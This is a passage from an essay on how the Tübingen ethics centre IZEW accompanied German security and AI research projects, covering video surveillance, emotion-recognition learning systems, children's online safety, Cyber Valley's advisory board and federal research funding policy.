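### The legitimacy objection and the reply

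The main objection to embedded accompaniment is that an ethicist paid within a project may lend it legitimacy without being able to stop it. MUSKAT is open to this objection. Fraunhofer IOSB could tell the public that ethics had the highest priority and name a respected ethics centre among its partners, yet neither institution describes any way the ethicists could have halted the work or insisted on a change. An ethicist can lend a project legitimacy without anyone acting in bad faith, since even a critical report shows that the project took ethics seriously enough to commission one.

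Some researchers who do this kind of work share the worry. In *Rechtliche Einhegung neuer polizeilicher Maßnahmen als Herausforderung*, Arzt and Rappold (2019) discuss the problems of ethical, legal and social research in security projects from a lawyer's point of view, and call for critical reflection on its role. In their slides of the same title, on the opportunities and risks of joining such projects, they list participation in "securitisation", the process by which more and more social questions are treated as security matters.

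*Forschen im Kontext von Videoüberwachung* (Möllers 2015) is better evidence than project descriptions because Möllers spent two years watching researchers at work, in a government-funded group that was developing an automated surveillance system. She also contributed to the MuViT handbook, and Maja Apelt, MuViT's partner in Potsdam, was one of her thesis examiners. But Möllers disguised the group's identity, so it is unclear whether MuViT supported this project. The group included lawyers but no ethicists, so the study provides only limited evidence about ethics accompaniment.

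The university researchers rejected the role of crime experts that the ministry had given them. They didn't feel qualified to define dangerous behaviour, and they preferred problems that were interesting in their own disciplines. To keep their funding, they presented these as practical problems of surveillance. The two police representatives stopped coming to project meetings about halfway through, and afterwards mainly watched demonstrations. The IT company that was supposed to integrate the system dropped out unofficially. At the final presentation, the researchers showed the company's slides and pretended that its representative was ill. If partners with such a central task can stop taking part in a project, so can an ethicist who only has to deliver a report.

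The researchers said that they lacked competence in data protection and left the final responsibility to the lawyers. Critics fear exactly this, that the presence of one specialist lets everyone else stop worrying. Yet the researchers also designed the system to delete personal data immediately after analysis.

Defenders of embedded accompaniment can cite this example, because advisers with early access can influence such a choice while it is still easy to make. But Möllers attributes the deletion rule largely to public criticism of surveillance, which the researchers felt they had to give in to. The lawyers in the project probably also helped by turning that criticism into a workable design.

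The reply is convincing for matters such as deletion, encryption and access to recordings. It is much weaker on whether the police should have the technology at all, because the ministry has usually decided to fund its development before the ethicists begin. Other important decisions may come long after they leave. Möllers had expected the researchers to write definitions of dangerous behaviour into the software, but the researchers were reluctant to decide what counted as dangerous. Whoever adapts such a system to a real square will have to decide. A separate grant wouldn't give the ethicists a veto either.

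### Use by German police

The lawyers in MuViT argued that the police could use intelligent video surveillance only if new laws expressly allowed it. Some German states now have such laws, as Norbert Pütter and Eric Töpfer describe in *Forschung und Innovation* (2024), an issue of the civil-liberties journal Bürgerrechte & Polizei/CILIP. Police in Bavaria may use pattern recognition to search for objects, and police in Baden-Württemberg may use it to search for behaviour that suggests a crime.

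The Baden-Württemberg police have been refining the software with a Fraunhofer institute in a pilot project in Mannheim, which was extended in 2023 until 2026. The Hamburg police have used the same technology since 2023 on the Hansaplatz, the kind of public place where the ethicists in MuViT had advised against using it.

Pütter and Töpfer warn that automation makes the police more likely to target someone wrongly. They also fear that biased training data and developers' ideas of normal behaviour could worsen existing discrimination, as Koch and colleagues had argued nine years earlier. Pütter and Töpfer add that by 2024 the gradual spread of police cameras in German cities no longer caused an outcry.

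## Digital projects, AI advisory bodies and federal research policy

### Values in software

Much of the department's digital work was unrelated to the police or airports and came from Jessica Heesen's group for media ethics, philosophy of technology and AI. Her subjects include freedom of expression on social media and children's privacy online, according to re:publica's *Jessica Heesen*. She joined the IZEW's board in November 2023, the month Ammicht Quinn stepped down as speaker.

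In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Responsibility in Technology Development*, Heesen explains that AI software has purposes and preferences "inscribed" in it. Developers could have chosen different ones, and their choices may benefit some groups and harm others. She therefore warns against treating a system's recommendation as if there were no alternative.

Heesen's main example is welfare. She says that India already uses AI to allocate food vouchers, and that the Dutch social affairs ministry used a programme called SyRI to look for people who might be receiving benefits in error, until the courts banned it. She wants developers to check the training data and test such systems for discrimination. The authority that buys a system must make sure it is reliable, and the staff who use it must broadly understand how it works and be able to overrule it.

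The staff probably have the hardest job. A case worker who roughly understands the software may spot an absurd decision, but is unlikely to notice that the software rejects one group slightly too often across thousands of files. Only the developers or the authority can detect this pattern, so the right to overrule the software is of little use unless they test for it.

### The 2016 report on crime prevention

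Heesen and Ammicht Quinn have worked together several times. Heesen helped with *Ethik in den Wissenschaften* (2015), the centre's anniversary volume, which Ammicht Quinn and Potthast edited. She was also one of seven colleagues who contributed to *Prävention und Freiheit* (Ammicht Quinn, Baur-Ahrens and colleagues, 2016), a report for the German Congress on Crime Prevention. The report has case studies on video surveillance, football violence, public participation, prevention using information technology, and crime prevention after the number of asylum seekers rose in 2015.

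Ammicht Quinn wrote the opening chapter, which is a good source for her method. She begins with Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. To survive, he must accept the restriction, know what the danger is and where it lies, and have a rope that holds and a capable crew who will untie him afterwards. The need to be untied is easy to forget when governments introduce security measures in an emergency.

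She then separates two kinds of moral judgement. Where values compete, people have to weigh them and reach a provisional answer that suits the case. But some measures are wrong whatever they achieve, because they treat people merely as a means, which Kant's ethics forbids. Her examples are torture to save lives, collecting and linking data about many people's lives without suspecting them of anything, and exposing some people's most intimate areas for security.

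The third example seems to go further than her team's 2011 report on body scanners. A scanner that marks a traveller's stoma bag exposes something intimate about her for the sake of security. In 2011 the team treated this exposure as something to weigh against security, and accepted scanners at airports under certain conditions. If the 2016 rule covers this case, no gain in security could justify the exposure. Ammicht Quinn doesn't mention scanners at this point and may have had only naked images in mind, but "some people" fits travellers with hidden disabilities better. A defender of scanners could reply that an airport doesn't use a traveller merely as a means if she has agreed to the scan. But her agreement counts for little if the alternative is a pat-down that would also find the bag.

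Ammicht Quinn also objects to treating security as the precondition for all other values, because nobody could then question it or ask whether it justifies the sacrifices made for it.

### KoBeLU, SIKID and Forum Privatheit

KoBeLU was a typical embedded project. From August 2016 to July 2019, the BMBF funded a consortium led by the University of Stuttgart, which included Audi and the car parts maker Mahle, to develop a learning system for vocational training. Offenburg University of Applied Sciences' *KoBeLU* describes a work surface onto which the system projects information, for instance when a learner touches an electronic component. Game elements were meant to keep learners motivated, and the system was to recognise their emotions and stress and respond like a personal coach. The developers planned to test it with apprentices, electrical engineering students and, for cooking, residents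 of care institutions.

The IZEW's subproject "Ethical Reflection and Assessment" dealt with data protection, privacy and people's autonomy when they interact with technology, according to the IZEW's *KoBeLU*. Emotion recognition raises such questions. A coach can use it to notice when a learner is frustrated and slow down, but the same data could show an employer which apprentices cope badly with pressure. An apprentice may not feel free to refuse, and a care home resident may depend even more on the people who run the test.

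The IZEW gives no method or result for its subproject. Offenburg mentions that the system would take data protection into account, but doesn't connect this with the ethicists. KoBeLU is therefore evidence that the partners wanted ethical advice, but not of what they did with it. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The developers would now probably have to remove the emotion recognition function or argue for an exception.

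The centre documented SIKID, a BMBF project on children's safety online, much more fully. Heesen and her colleague Ingrid Stapf led the ethics subproject from September 2021 to December 2024. The IZEW also headed the consortium, which included psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin and media lawyers at the Hans Bredow Institute. The partners studied dangers children face when they communicate online, such as bullying, hate speech, sexual approaches by adults and the sharing of intimate pictures without consent.

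The ethicists first had to decide how researchers could ask children about such experiences without frightening or retraumatising them. The team read the literature on research with children, discussed drafts with the other partners at fortnightly meetings and a workshop, and in 2022 published 12 guidelines on matters such as informed consent, confidentiality and the role of parents. The team then sorted the online risks by four stages of childhood, and worked with the lawyers to map who was responsible for dealing with them. They found more than 120 institutions in Germany alone, with only weak links between the security authorities and the rest, according to the IZEW's *Sicherheit für Kinder in der digitalen Welt*.

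They argued mainly that protecting children shouldn't restrict their right to take part in digital life. A child who can judge a risk and knows where to get help is safer, so the team counts children's abilities as a security resource. *Security for Children in the Digital Society* (Schelenz, Stapf and Heesen 2023) presents early results in English. The team also wrote a position paper on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In November 2024, the consortium published a "compass" with proposals for platforms, schools, the police and lawmakers.

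SIKID produced clear results, but they are guidelines and proposals. Stapf and a colleague interviewed experts, including staff of Google/YouTube and TikTok, yet the final report names no platform that changed its service. The guidelines for research with children are the most likely to have a lasting effect, because other researchers can apply them directly. Unlike in KoBeLU, the ethicists in SIKID helped define the problem and had no device to justify.

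Forum Privatheit, a network for research on privacy and self-determination in the digital world, was another of the media ethics group's long-running commitments. It brought ethicists together with lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists to study privacy across many technologies. The University of Tübingen lists the IZEW's part in it under Heesen's research focus. The network's work was closer to parallel accompaniment, since nobody in it had to finish a particular product. The IZEW's contribution to such a large group is hard to isolate. Heesen's group has continued to study privacy, and three of its nine projects in 2025 were ministry-funded studies of the subject, one on people's different needs for protection, one on virtual worlds and one on business models for web analytics.

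### Advising on AI

Ammicht Quinn and Heesen also advise on AI outside individual projects. Ammicht Quinn sits on the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, the BMBF's national platform for AI, according to Cyber Valley's *Prof. Regina Ammicht Quinn*. Heesen directed the platform's working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics when it wrote an ethics guideline for developers, providers, users and people affected by AI. The guideline derives criteria for regulating AI from principles such as self-determination, justice and the protection of privacy.

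Heesen calls professional and company codes of ethics a weak form of regulation, and legal requirements such as certification a strong one. The guideline is weak by this standard because it offers orientation that nobody has to follow. She doesn't seem to think that guidelines can replace laws. In a 2025 article listed in the IZEW's annual review, she and Tori Ekstrand of the University of North Carolina criticised the EU's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act for putting big technology companies before fairness.

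The second body grew out of a protest against Cyber Valley, an AI research campus in Stuttgart and Tübingen that partners from science, industry and politics founded in 2016. In late November 2018 activists occupied a university lecture hall in Tübingen for some days. They objected to Cyber Valley's collaboration with private companies and demanded more transparency and a public say in its decisions. Ammicht Quinn recalls in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026) that their main slogan was "Amazon not in Tübingen!" and that they also feared weapons research and more pressure on a difficult housing market.

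Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning, arrived to give a lecture and found the building occupied. He admits that he and his colleagues had never tried to explain their work to the town, because it hadn't occurred to them that anyone would want to know. Ammicht Quinn was giving a lecture series on algorithmic discrimination in the same building, and the occupiers moved their sleeping bags aside for it. In her view, they had general worries about AI and made no concrete demands. That is a little unfair, since their demands to keep Amazon out and disclose any weapons research were fairly concrete.

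Cyber Valley set up its Public Advisory Board in response, along with a citizens' council on AI and other public events. The board elected Ammicht Quinn as its spokesperson in November 2019, and she still held the post in 2026. At first its members reviewed proposals for research projects and made non-binding recommendations. The board mainly pointed out where research needed to be more interdisciplinary. According to Ammicht Quinn, it expressly did not see itself as a moral control body.

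This answers only part of the criticism. A board that comments on research proposals can ask who might misuse the results, but it has no say over which companies come to Tübingen or what happens to rents. Ammicht Quinn is also close to the researchers whose work the board reviewed. She works at one of the universities behind the campus, and from 2019 to 2021 she was on the steering committee of a research cluster on machine learning. This helps her understand the proposals, but the occupiers might have preferred someone from outside.

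There is little evidence of what the board changed. Cyber Valley (2020) quotes Ulrich Hemel, whom the board elected as deputy spokesperson in March 2020, as saying that the researchers' ethical sensitivity had already "developed enormously". But this was only the board's third meeting, and he was judging his own committee's work. Cyber Valley gives no example of a proposal that researchers revised or withdrew on the board's advice, so the worry that ethicists lend legitimacy to projects they can't stop applies here too.

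### Ethics in the ministry's funding rules

Ethicists can have a much wider effect by influencing what the research ministry asks of all its projects. The ministry was already rethinking this in late 2008, while Ammicht Quinn's team was working on body scanners. In *Eröffnungsansprache*, her opening address to a congress on security research, the minister, Annette Schavan, said that the first calls for proposals had set out various lines of research and simply added a part for the humanities, and that this had not been enough. That day the ministry opened a separate funding line for social and institutional questions about security.

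Schavan, who had studied ethics, disliked the German word for accompanying research because she thought nobody wants merely to accompany what others do. She wanted ethicists to drive development from the beginning and refused to use them to win public acceptance. Ammicht Quinn's team also rejected this role for ethicists in its 2011 report.

The minister's promise had limits, because ethicists were to help make a scanner that "sees more and shows less" and could hardly advise the ministry to drop the idea. She called the airport scanners of the time completely unacceptable, but thought it would be irresponsible not to work on technology that could find ceramic knives and explosives. She also had an economic motive. Germany's security market was worth €10 billion and growing by 7 to 8 per cent a year, and she expected products that respected privacy to sell better.

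Ammicht Quinn advised the ministry directly. The BMBF names her as a member of the scientific committee for its dialogue on the social aspects of security research. She later chaired the ministry's Scientific Programme Board for Security Research, whose members attended a forum in 2016. Its members advised mainly on the aims of the research, putting results into practice, and coordination with European programmes.

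In its programme for 2012 to 2017, the federal government put the social aspects of civil security first among its research themes, ahead of urban security and infrastructure (Bundesregierung 2012). This was a clear change from the early calls that Schavan had described. But critics in parliament thought the higher status might exist only "at first sight". According to a Deutscher Bundestag document, the programme was so general, and named so few project topics, that its real direction remained unclear. BMBF's *Objectives of the civil security research programme* also states that researchers always take care to consider social aspects, which a consortium could do in many ways, with or without an ethicist.

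In May 2010 the programme board recommended keeping the existing practical distinction between civil and military research. Members of parliament criticised this advice in a document of the Deutscher Bundestag (2012), objecting that the word "civil" concealed the programme's military character. It is unclear whether Ammicht Quinn was already on the board when it made the recommendation.

The IZEW probably had some influence on these changes, given how long Ammicht Quinn sat on the committees, but it was one of several groups giving advice. Schavan thanked a Fraunhofer institute, sociologists in Freiburg and a Max Planck institute for organising the congress and helping to identify what research was needed.

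The ministry could have reached much the same policy without Tübingen, because similar ideas were coming from elsewhere. The European Commission has ethics experts review proposals that raise ethical problems and can make funding depend on changes, which gives the reviewers a power that the Tübingen ethicists never had. Technology assessment, which studies the likely effects of a technology on society, has an even longer history, and the German parliament has had its own office for it since 1990. By the mid-2010s, scholars in that field were discussing how it related to "responsible innovation", an approach that the EU promoted. The volume *Responsible Innovation* (2015) includes a chapter on automated video surveillance.

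### Integrated research and practice since 2025

The ministry later adopted the term "integrated research" for projects in which ethical, legal and social questions are part of the technical work from the start. Mone Spindler, Wulf Loh and two other Tübingen researchers wrote a handbook on the subject with legal scholars in Berlin and innovation researchers at Fraunhofer, according to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Spindler was also the lead author of a 2019 chapter in the IZEW's *Research Focus Technology Ethics* on methods for achieving integration.

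Ammicht Quinn's team had recommended almost the opposite after its scanner project, when it wanted ethics research to remain organisationally separate. The centre's influence may therefore have come more from its staff's experience inside technical projects than from that advice.

The IZEW's ethicists are now usually integrated into the technology projects. In 2025 the ministry funded ten of the 21 projects in the four groups that Ammicht Quinn's former staff lead. In nearly all ten, the IZEW was a consortium partner or had its own subproject. In VIKING, on trustworthy AI for the police, Lou Therese Brandner's subproject dealt with how to turn ethical requirements into something developers can apply. In PREVENT, on training against disinformation campaigns, the ethicists' task was to accompany and evaluate the work, and they presented a guide for security authorities at the final workshop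 in April 2025.

Ethicists also make things themselves. In PRETINA, a project on eye tracking that protects privacy, two of them took a virtual reality game to the Gamescom trade fair in Cologne in August 2025 to show players what their eye movements can reveal. BRIDGE, a new project that supports several robotics teams, still uses the older model, in which ethicists work in parallel with technical teams.

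In 2025, Spindler, Bellon and seven co-authors from the Cluster Integrated Research, a network in which the IZEW takes part, published *Bitte intervenieren Sie!* ("Please intervene!"), a paper on interventions to strengthen the place of ethical, legal and social questions in technical projects. Its subject suggests that the people who do this work are not satisfied with how well these questions are integrated.
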